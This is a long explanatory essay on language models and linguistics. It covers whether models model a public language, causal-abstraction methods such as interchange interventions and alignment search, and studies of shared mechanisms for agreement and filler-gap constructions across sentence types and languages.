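Grindrod proposes that a language model is a model of a public language, meaning the language of a community rather than something in each speaker's head. English in this sense has conventions, dialects and a history, which sociolinguists already study. Grindrod accepts that linguists can also study the mental system that interests Chomsky, and thinks Dupre's objections have force if language models are meant to model that system. The objections are much weaker if the models are meant to model a public language, because text is part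 of that language and not just indirect evidence of it.

A critic might say that a language model is only a model of its training text. Csaba Veres has suggested calling it a "corpus model" for this reason. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that the training text is a sample of what people write, and that a model which predicts text outside the sample has captured something more general. They add that developers usually train models further with human feedback, so the models don't learn only from the original text.

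Suzuki and Sugawara treat language models as models of what is possible. They compare them with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter move around a grid until, say, a third of their neighbours are of their own kind, and end up segregated. Schelling's model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't show why any real city is segregated. Likewise, a network that learned parasitic gaps without innate grammar would undermine the claim that nobody could learn them without it. To explain how people actually learn them, a model would need to receive similar input, behave like people across a wide range of tasks and have internal states that correspond to those of the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara think current models fall short on all of these. They therefore disagree both with those who dismiss language models and with Steven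 Piantadosi, who argues that the models' success refutes Chomsky's approach.

Ladyman and Nefdt argue that a model can capture real structure in language without revealing the mechanism that produces it. Newton's theory predicted the orbits of the planets accurately but did not explain how gravity crosses empty space. People could also measure temperature precisely long before they had a good theory of what temperature is. Similarly, a language model could capture what is possible in English even if it works quite differently from a brain.

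These proposals answer the charge that language models are irrelevant to linguistics, but a good model of something need not know it, just as a thermometer measures temperature without knowing anything about heat. Grindrod's proposal bears most directly on knowledge. If English is a set of public conventions, a network that follows them in new sentences arguably knows English, however it does so. But if English is a state of the human mind, as Chomsky and Dupre hold, a network could write flawless English without knowing it.

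## Can experiments show which rule a network follows?

Several of these positions depend on facts about a network's internal steps. Davies's account requires one cause behind agreement in many sentences, and Millière wants to know whether a model follows the steps of a linguist's algorithm. The experiments that delete or reverse grammatical number show that BERT uses this information. They don't show whether BERT uses the number of the subject or of the first noun, or what procedure it follows to get from that number to a verb form.

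Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network follows a particular rule. Researchers write the rule as a simple algorithm, pair each of its variables with part of the network's activations, and check whether changing those activations affects the network's output the way changing the variable would affect the algorithm's. Futrell and Mahowald give more weight to causal interventions and probes than to behavioural tests when they argue that language models represent hierarchical structure.

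### Swapping one variable

"Agree with the subject" can be an algorithm with a single variable, N:

1. Find the subject and set N to the number of its head.
2. If N is plural, choose "are". If N is singular, choose "is".

We start with two openings, "The key to the cabinet" (the base) and "The keys to the cabinet" (the source). We run the algorithm on the base, but between the two steps we replace N with its value for the source. Step 2 now gives "are", although the base still contains "key".

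An experimenter can do the same to a network with an interchange intervention. Suppose they suspect that part of the vector for the last word before the verb stores N. They run the network on the source and record that part. Then they run it on the base, overwrite the same part with the recorded numbers and let the later layers continue as usual. If that part does store N, the network should now prefer "are".

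The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this works for every swap. In symbols,

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where τ translates activations into values of the variables, and ω translates changes to the activations into changes to the variables.

Swaps can also separate two ideas about what the activations store.

| Base | Source | Verb if they store the subject's number | Verb if they store the first noun's number |
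|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinet | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The key to the cabinet | In the cabinet the keys | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | In the cabinets the key | is | are |

Only the last two rows distinguish between the ideas. The first row still rules out the possibility that the activations store the number of the nearest noun, because that noun is "cabinet" in both openings.

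The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network chooses the verb that the algorithm gives. Suppose an experimenter makes 100 swaps, 80 like the first two rows and 20 like the last two. The network gives the expected verb in 76 of the 80, and in the other 20 it follows the subject's number 15 times and the first noun's 5 times. (These figures are invented.) The scores are then

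subject's number: (76 + 15) / 100 = 91%

first noun's number: (76 + 5) / 100 = 81%

Both look good because most of the swaps cannot distinguish the two ideas. On the 20 that can, the scores are 75% and 25%.

A score of 91% also leaves it unclear whether the network follows the subject rule with some errors or follows some other rule exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that one can always fit the network better with a more complicated algorithm that includes the exceptions. They think the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if it predicts new cases better. Without some preference for simpler algorithms, a network could never misrepresent anything, because every error would count as part of the rule.

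### Learning where the variable is

A network doesn't have to keep a variable in its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of units that matched these two intermediate results, but they did find a match after rotating the activations, which means describing the same vectors with a new set of axes.

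Distributed alignment search learns these axes. In its simplest form it looks for a single direction a, a vector of length 1. If b is the base's activation vector and s is the source's, the swap produces

new vector = b + (s·a − b·a) a

which gives b the source's value along a and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. The vectors invented earlier, key = (4, −5), keys = (5, −4) and senators = (−4, 5), show the effect. A word's number depended on the sum of its two activations, so the matching direction is a = (1, 1)/√2. With "key" as the base and "senators" as the source, the new vector is (4, −5) + (1, 1) = (5, −4), which is exactly the vector for "keys". The swap has copied the plural from "senators" and nothing else.

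The search begins with a random direction. It keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts a, over many pairs of sentences, to make

−Σ log P(the verb the algorithm gives | base, source, a)

as small as possible. The full method can give each variable several axes. The function that converts activations into the new coordinates is the alignment map. Unlike a probe, alignment search learns to make the swap succeed, so it may find a direction that controls the verb whether or not the network normally uses it.

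### CausalGym

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared alignment search with six other ways of choosing a direction. One took the direction from a linear probe, and another subtracted the average vector for one class, such as singular, from the average for the other. They used 29 linguistic tasks, nearly all adapted from an existing set of grammatical tests, and open Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base might be "The author near the senators" and the source "The authors near the senators". The subject is also the first noun, so this swap cannot separate the subject's number from the first noun's. For each task, they found a direction with 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others.

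They measured how far a swap moved the model's preference, using the log odds-ratio:

log [ P(is)/P(are) before the swap × P(are)/P(is) after it ]

If "is" is four times as probable as "are" before the swap, and "are" is four times as probable as "is" afterwards, the measure is log 16, or about 2.8 with natural logarithms. Zero means the swap had no effect.

Alignment search trains on the model's output, so it might learn to force the right output without finding a feature the model uses. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. In the control version of a pronoun task, the swap had to make the model output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Selectivity is again the difference between the method's success on the real task and its success on the control.

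| Parameters | Effect: alignment search | Effect: probe | Effect: random direction | Selectivity: alignment search | Selectivity: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 0.02 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 0.03 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Alignment search had by far the largest effects, but from 160 million parameters upwards it was less selective than the probe. Arora and colleagues attribute much of its lead to the fact that it had access to the model's output while it was being trained. It even found effects in an untrained 1-billion-parameter model. The probe's smaller effects are in one way more convincing, because the probe was trained without information about how swaps changed the output, but its directions still moved the model's predictions far more than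 random ones did.

They also followed the 1-billion-parameter model through training on a filler-gap task. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is complete, but if "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs a word such as "him" at the end. At training step 2,000, swaps had an effect at "that" or "who", at the next "the" and at the last word. The main verb became important only after step 10,000. The mechanism seems to have developed in distinct stages, with the model first moving the information directly to the end and later passing it through words in between.

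### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
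- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm. It must be possible to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The sentences about the keys can illustrate the proof. Suppose the map gives every opening its own code number and writes that number in every coordinate. With just two coordinates, if "The key to the cabinet" is number 23 and "The keys to the cabinet" is number 17, the first becomes (23, 23) and the second becomes (17, 17). The first coordinate is supposed to store N, and in a sense it does, because anyone who knows that the opening is number 17 can work out that its subject is plural.

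Swapping the first coordinate turns (23, 23) into (17, 23). No opening has this vector, since an opening has the same number in both coordinates, so the map can convert (17, 23) back into any activations not already in use. The algorithm gives "are" for this swap, so the map converts (17, 23) into activations that make the network output "are". Such activations exist by the third assumption, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are always enough to give each mixed vector its own. For an algorithm that gives "is" after the same swap, the map would instead convert (17, 23) into activations that produce "is".

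The network never has to compute N, because the map contains the answer for every possible swap. This is much like the earlier proof that a good enough probe can recover any property of a sentence from BERT's activations.

The second and third assumptions are the most open to question. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. They concede that some networks may be unable to produce every output, but cite evidence that this is rarely a problem for language models.

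### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but leaves open whether anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn such maps, using neural networks that can run in reverse and adding layers to make the maps more powerful.

Sutter and colleagues began with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the algorithms that compare pairs fitted the first layers of a small network much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even for a network with random parameters. One algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the answer in a single step, stayed at around 50% whatever the map. The researchers think their maps were too small for this algorithm, because a map trained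 on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples.

They then tested Pythia models on openings such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In this opening the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, A. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on models of every size before any training. The maps also fitted the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less well. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

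Training did change how complicated the map had to be. The model with 410 million parameters began to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and a linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's own fairly closely. One explanation is that the map has to perform most of the computation at first and the model gradually takes it over. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned some of the task.

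In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which method each network used because they had trained it to use that method. The statements "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" are always true or false together, but they involve different intermediate steps. Some networks learned the first method and others the second. Linear maps perfectly fitted the method each network had learned, but fitted the other method only about 75% or 65% of the time. Nonlinear maps fitted both almost perfectly. This is good evidence that nonlinear maps can hide a real difference between methods. It is weaker evidence that linear maps always identify the right one, because the training made each network store the intermediate results in separate units, where a linear map can easily find them.

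### More than one correct explanation

Even without powerful maps, several algorithms can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One of many ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether the first is on alone or the second is on alone. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every group of units.

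They tried two algorithms and found that both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone and then interpreting each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

The problem grew with network size. The median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 in those with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though adding operations beyond four made no clear difference. That gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same units, but Méloux and colleagues did not test any.

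This resembles Quine's challenge about rival grammars, except that the rivals here match on the tested interventions as well as the outputs. It also shows that allowing only linear maps would not guarantee a single answer, because Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of units without even rotating the activations.

A related dispute is about swaps that work for the wrong reason. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping activations along a direction can produce an "interpretability illusion", by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose two activations, x and y, have these properties:

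- x is 1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, but the later layers ignore it.
- y is always 0, but the later layers would strongly favour "are" if it were positive.

Now suppose we take a singular base (−1, 0) and replace its component along a = (1, 1)/√2 with that of a plural source (1, 0). The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The verb changes to "are" because y is now positive, although the network never uses x or y to choose a verb in ordinary sentences.

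Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. They also argued, as Méloux and colleagues recount, that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop alignment search, co-wrote both papers. That reply is adequate if the goal is control, but someone who wants to know how the model ordinarily chooses "are" has more reason to worry, because the swap in the example above controls the verb through a pathway the model doesn't normally use to choose it.

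### Which maps to allow

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. These can't assign an arbitrary result to every swap, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they gave the right answer for the networks trained to use a known method. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols broke this assumption. They stored each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so two occurrences of a symbol lay on the same line and no linear map could separate them. Language models seem to represent the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map with two axes can isolate the plane that contains it. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores in a truly nonlinear way. The experiments on BERT make a linear map a reasonable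 choice for grammatical number, but it doesn't rule out dormant pathways or the effects that Arora and colleagues found in an untrained model.

Another option is to allow complex maps but count their complexity against them. Then a map that needs eight layers is weaker evidence than one that needs a single matrix, even if both score 100%. But it is hard to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, and Sutter and colleagues say they never resolved it. They see no principled way to make the trade-off for alignment maps either.

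Testing the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network is easy and catches the worst cases. If an eight-layer map scores 100% on a model with random parameters, a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. But a low score on the untrained copy does not prove that the trained network uses this algorithm rather than a rival. In the networks trained on a known logical method, the wrong method also scored nearly 100% with nonlinear maps, and testing an untrained copy cannot show which of the two methods those networks use.

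Testing on new cases is more demanding. The maps that scored 100% on untrained Pythia models were tested on new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, they could no longer find a good fit for the untrained model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. So it matters how the new cases differ from the old ones. For agreement, a researcher could learn a direction from sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and test it with new nouns, and with openings like "In the cabinet the keys", where the subject is not the first noun.

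### Prediction as the test

Philosophers have faced this kind of problem too. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost anything runs almost any program if the only requirement is that the system's states can be matched to the program's states. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even with this causal requirement.

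They accept its conclusion. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some allowed translation. If every translation is allowed, the network implements all the algorithms in the theorem. They think this is still meaningful, because each translation specifies how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it.

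Their example is a system that compares two pairs of objects by storing the final answer and whether the first pair match, but not whether the second pair match. One can still define that missing variable from the other two, because the second pair match exactly when the two stored values agree. Under this definition, the system implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately, yet few people would say it solves the task that way.

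Geiger and colleagues think such an explanation is a poor guide to new cases. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, we can predict that the child will also manage with arrows pointing up or down. This prediction assumes that the child will apply the same procedure to arrows, and a contrived translation gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Huang and colleagues then used those variables to predict how the models would behave on variations of a task, such as a question about prices that switched to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

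Their reply understates the problem when they say that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but for most of the other algorithms the maps could be learned and worked on new examples. The appeal to prediction does not depend on this point, because the maps for untrained models failed when the names changed.

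Testing predictions also doesn't always identify a single algorithm. The XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so there are hardly any new cases that could distinguish between its many explanations. Language has no such limit, so someone who claims that a direction stores the subject's number can fix that direction in advance and then test it on verbs, nouns and sentence structures that weren't used to find it.

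## Do different constructions and languages share one mechanism?

The same rule of English grammar determines the verb form in "The keys are here", "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys that the man holds are here". If a network follows this rule, some part of the network should affect the verb in all three sentences. If it has learned a separate pattern for each kind of sentence, researchers should be able to change one pattern without changing the others.

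How much this matters depends on what counts as knowledge. On Davies's account, a model with three habits would tacitly know three narrow rules but not the general one. On the behavioural and real-patterns views, the general rule could still be true of that model, because its verbs would still follow it. Sceptics who think models learn only statistics about strings of words should expect mechanisms tied to particular words and word orders, and would find widespread sharing hard to explain.

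Two constructions can share a mechanism in two senses. The model may process both with the same components, such as attention heads, or it may encode a property of both along the same direction in its activations. Evidence for one kind of sharing isn't necessarily evidence for the other, because a single head can carry different information in different sentences, and different heads can add to the same direction.

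### Agreement in different sentence structures

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied interchange interventions to single neurons, meaning individual units of the network. While GPT-2 processed an opening such as "The mother behind the cars", they gave one neuron its value from the same opening with "mothers", and measured

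effect = (r after the change / r before the change) − 1

where r is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. A large effect means that this neuron alone pushes the model strongly towards the other verb form.

Finlayson and colleagues did this for 300 openings of each of six structures. When the subject came right before its verb, the neurons with the largest effects were in the top layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. Transformer-XL, a similar model, showed the same split. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, had one pattern for all the structures.

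GPT-2 could show this split even if it had only one rule, because it would still need an extra step when other words separate the subject from the verb. When the subject comes right before the verb, the model predicts the verb from the subject's own vector, which already contains its number, so changing that vector can affect the verb up to the top layer. Otherwise, attention has to carry the number to a later vector, and changing the subject's vector after that has no effect.

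*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found overlapping circuits, which may seem to contradict this. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. People find these directions, called features, easier to interpret than single neurons. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

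The circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" has two paths. In one, features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the main verb. Marks and colleagues found that this circuit overlapped heavily with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", but less with the circuits for sentences in which the subject is right next to its verb. Both studies therefore found the same division between adjacent and separated subjects. However, the version of the circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

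The most detailed circuit so far comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026), which studied sentences like the one about the keys. The study reduced the main path for agreement in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act on the subject's vector and respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect which verb form the model prefers.

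They scored the circuit with the agreement gap G = log(P(is)/P(are)). G averaged 3.48 in sentences with a singular subject and fell to 0.76 when they replaced the circuit's activations with average ones, so the circuit was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78% necessary. Making the subject plural moved G to −3.48. Keeping the subject singular but giving the circuit its activations from the plural sentence moved G to −2.29, so the circuit was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83% sufficient. They then tested it on other kinds of sentence (some of the examples below are illustrative).

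| Sentence type | Example | Necessary (%) | Sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The key to the cabinet | 78 | 83 |
| Relative clause about the subject's action | The man that likes the boys | 86 | 89 |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The key that the men hold | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing in between | The key | 67 | 78 |
| Wikipedia sentences | The cost of construction | 73 | 82 |

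Yao and colleagues had found the circuit using only the first type, so this is strong evidence that several structures rely mostly on one mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number, so the circuit is not the whole mechanism. The researchers also picked some of the 18 neurons by hand. The circuit failed when they added an adverb to the end of the opening, although the grammatical rule is the same with an adverb. The subject was also the first noun in these sentence types, so the circuit could be following the first noun's number rather than the subject's.

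### Different kinds of agreement

English also has agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these keys", not "this keys") and between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared units across all of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. In each of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, it identified the 1% of units whose activations differed most between each set's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

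The units selected using one half of a set overlapped by 63–95% with those selected using the other half, compared with 1% expected by chance. Deleting the units selected for a set lowered accuracy on that set by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for deleting random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 sets, which is evidence against the network having a part that handles syntax in general.

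Agreement was the main exception to this specialisation. Test sets for determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for reflexives. Test sets for different types of agreement shared 15–23% on average, while those for agreement shared only 6–8% with everything else. Quantifiers and irregular forms, which BLiMP also treats as categories, had very little overlap even within each category.

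Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is close to the lowest overlap between types of agreement. Some of the overlap between types of agreement may therefore come from units that respond to a change of word. The researchers deleted each set of units separately and didn't test whether the shared units are responsible for several kinds of agreement. They describe their analyses as mainly correlational.

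### Questions, relative clauses and clefts

Filler-gap constructions are a harder test of whether constructions share a mechanism, because they look so different. Most linguistic theories hold that "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" share an important feature, a gap after "ate". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models treat seven such constructions alike. They paired each with a similar sentence that has no gap. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in 16,622 English sentences from the web, with both kinds of embedded question counted together.

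| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. | 308 |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. | 308 |
| Main question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
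| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. | 6 |

They used alignment search to learn a single direction in the activations that controls whether the model expects a gap. They learned it from six constructions and tested it on the seventh, for example clefts. After "It was clear that the man liked", the model should expect an object. If clefts share a mechanism with the other six constructions, replacing the activation's value along the learned direction with the value from a sentence that has a gap should make the model expect the sentence to end there instead.

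They measured success with the log odds-ratio from CausalGym, taking the highest value in any layer. They also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), which shouldn't affect the grammar. The table shows averages for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calculated from the coefficients of a regression they fitted to their results.

| Word at which they made the swap | Known construction, same filler type | Known construction, other filler type | New construction, same filler type | New construction, other filler type |
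|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filler ("who") | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| The noun ("man") | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The verb ("liked") | 11.6 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

At the verb, a direction worked almost as well on a construction it had never been trained on as on the constructions it had. Even the lowest figure there, 6.8, means that the swap changed the odds by a factor of several hundred. But switching between people and things weakened the effect far more than switching constructions did. The direction seems to combine the presence of a gap with information about what fills it, which standard accounts of English treat separately.

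Two controls strengthen the evidence for a shared mechanism. Directions learned from filler-gap sentences had much less effect on subject-verb agreement over a similar distance, so they don't just carry any information from early in the sentence to its end. They also had much less effect on the choice between "ran", which needs no object, and "liked", which does. Those sentences end like the filler-gap pairs, with a full stop or an object, so a direction that only made a full stop more likely should have worked on them too.

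Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald then learned a direction from each construction separately and compared how well the directions transferred to the other constructions. Rarer constructions tended to gain more from directions learned on other constructions, and pseudo-clefts gained the most. Directions learned from more common constructions tended to transfer better, though this relationship was weak. Relative clauses, the most common of the seven, transferred poorly to the rest, and topicalisation gained little despite being rare.

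The researchers explain both exceptions by differences in form. Transfer was stronger between constructions that matched in the type of filler, whether the subject and auxiliary are inverted (as in "did the man"), the kind of phrase that contains the clause, and whether the filler comes first for emphasis or because grammar requires it. Relative clauses and topicalisation have unusual combinations of these properties. The researchers propose that a model builds robust mechanisms for constructions it sees often and reuses those mechanisms for similar, rarer ones. With so few constructions, almost any two exceptions could be explained this way, so the proposal needs testing on more constructions.

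They also tried directions learned from single clauses on longer sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked on the first few words, which are the same in both kinds of sentence, mostly stopped working at "said", and recovered by "liked". The drop at "said" is a problem for the idea that one mechanism applies in every clause, although nothing before "said" indicates that the sentence is longer.

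Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, question the method but support the main finding. They found that directions from alignment search worked much less well on new vocabulary and new sentence templates, so they instead swapped a component's whole output between two sentences, which requires no training. In a Pythia model with 128 attention heads, the same three heads carried the information from filler to verb in all seven constructions, including on new words. They also found shared heads in larger Pythia models and in Google's Gemma 3.

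Kumon and Yanaka found no such sharing for negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, such as negation or a question. The components that mattered after "No student" differed from those that mattered in conditionals or after superlatives. They suggest that this is because the contexts that allow "any" depend partly on meaning. The result is also relevant to the filler-gap findings because it shows that the method doesn't find sharing everywhere.

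Strengthening the three heads made the model more accurate on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs, including types that Kumon and Yanaka hadn't used to find the heads. It also improved subject-verb agreement, but only when a phrase or clause containing another noun came between subject and verb. The heads may therefore carry information across intervening structure in general, not just for filler-gaps. That would be compatible with the weak transfer Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald found between filler-gaps and agreement, because the same heads could carry a gap in one direction and grammatical number in another.

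### From one language to another

Gemma 2B apparently uses a shared mechanism for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish, rather than learning agreement separately in each. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compared the model's circuits for the two languages. In both, one attention head writes the subject's number along a direction in the activations, and a few neurons in the last layers read it. Altering the activations along the direction found in English also flipped the number of Spanish verbs.

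Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the search to number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. With sparse autoencoders, they found many features that are active for the same grammatical property in many languages. When they deleted only these shared features, classifiers that identify the properties fell to nearly chance accuracy in every language. They could also change the grammar of the models' translations by manipulating the features, which is better evidence that the models use these features. Llama 3 learned mostly from English text, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared features.

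Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026) tested three constructions in fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The constructions were subject-verb agreement ("The man near the cabinet is"), the gender of pronouns ("Mary lied because she") and filler-gap dependencies ("I know what she saw"). Not every language has all three in a suitable form; Chinese, for example, has no number agreement between subject and verb. For each construction, the researchers learned a direction in one language and swapped activations along it in the others.

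The directions transferred between languages in all three constructions and all four models, and worked significantly better than on the controls. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Belonging to the same family, such as Romance or Germanic, made a less consistent difference and had no detectable effect for filler-gaps. Model size alone made no significant difference, contrary to the study's prediction that smaller models would share more because they have less room for separate mechanisms.

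They also expected languages with more training text to supply the most useful directions, as common constructions tend to do in English. In the one model whose training data they could examine, the amount of text was only weakly related to transfer for two of the three constructions. Some languages both supplied and received a lot of transfer, and these tended to be most similar to the others. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages, so it could easily change with a different sample.

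Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar gradient with a different method. In Gemma, the units for Russian agreement overlapped with the English ones by 10%, and the units for Chinese agreement by only 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Overlap was much lower between languages than within one, so the models seem to combine some shared parts with many specific ones.

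### Shared words, positions and plurals

A direction could transfer between sentences because it stands for particular words, rather than because the sentences share a rule. It would then work wherever those words or their translations appear. The sentences in the multilingual study were close translations, so a direction learned from "man" and "men" might only link them to the Italian "uomo" and "uomini". Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. They first checked whether a swap could also make the model choose between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and it mostly couldn't. They then kept the same openings but used different grammatical continuations, and the directions for number agreement and filler-gaps still worked.

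These checks make it unlikely that the directions only promote particular output words. Vocabulary could still contribute to the gradient between languages, because languages with similar grammar usually also have related words and share pieces of text. The researchers found that these kinds of similarity are correlated and didn't have enough data to separate their effects. Transfer also occurs between languages written in different scripts, so shared spelling isn't the whole explanation.

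Position is a weaker explanation for the filler-gap results, because the filler is the first word of "Who did the man like?" but comes after "It was" in a cleft. Kumon and Yanaka also tested sentences like "Paris is the capital of" as a control, where the model has to use an early word to predict one a similar distance away. The pattern of important components was different, so the three heads don't simply connect any words that far apart.

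For agreement, the hardest alternative to exclude is that a model represents plurality the same way in both languages but uses a separate rule in each to choose the verb. For example, it could represent the English "keys" and the Spanish "llaves" alike because both refer to more than one thing. The control tasks in the multilingual study don't exclude this, because neither choosing a pronoun's gender nor expecting a gap depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The experiments on BERT left a similar possibility open.

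Some evidence suggests that models reuse more than a representation of plurality across languages and verbs. The neurons that read the number signal in Gemma 2B were much the same for English and Spanish. In the 18-neuron circuit, eight neurons act after the number has reached the last word before the verb, and the circuit still worked with new subjects and verbs. That would be surprising if every verb had its own rule. But Yao and colleagues generally changed the whole circuit at once, so their results don't isolate the step from number to verb form.

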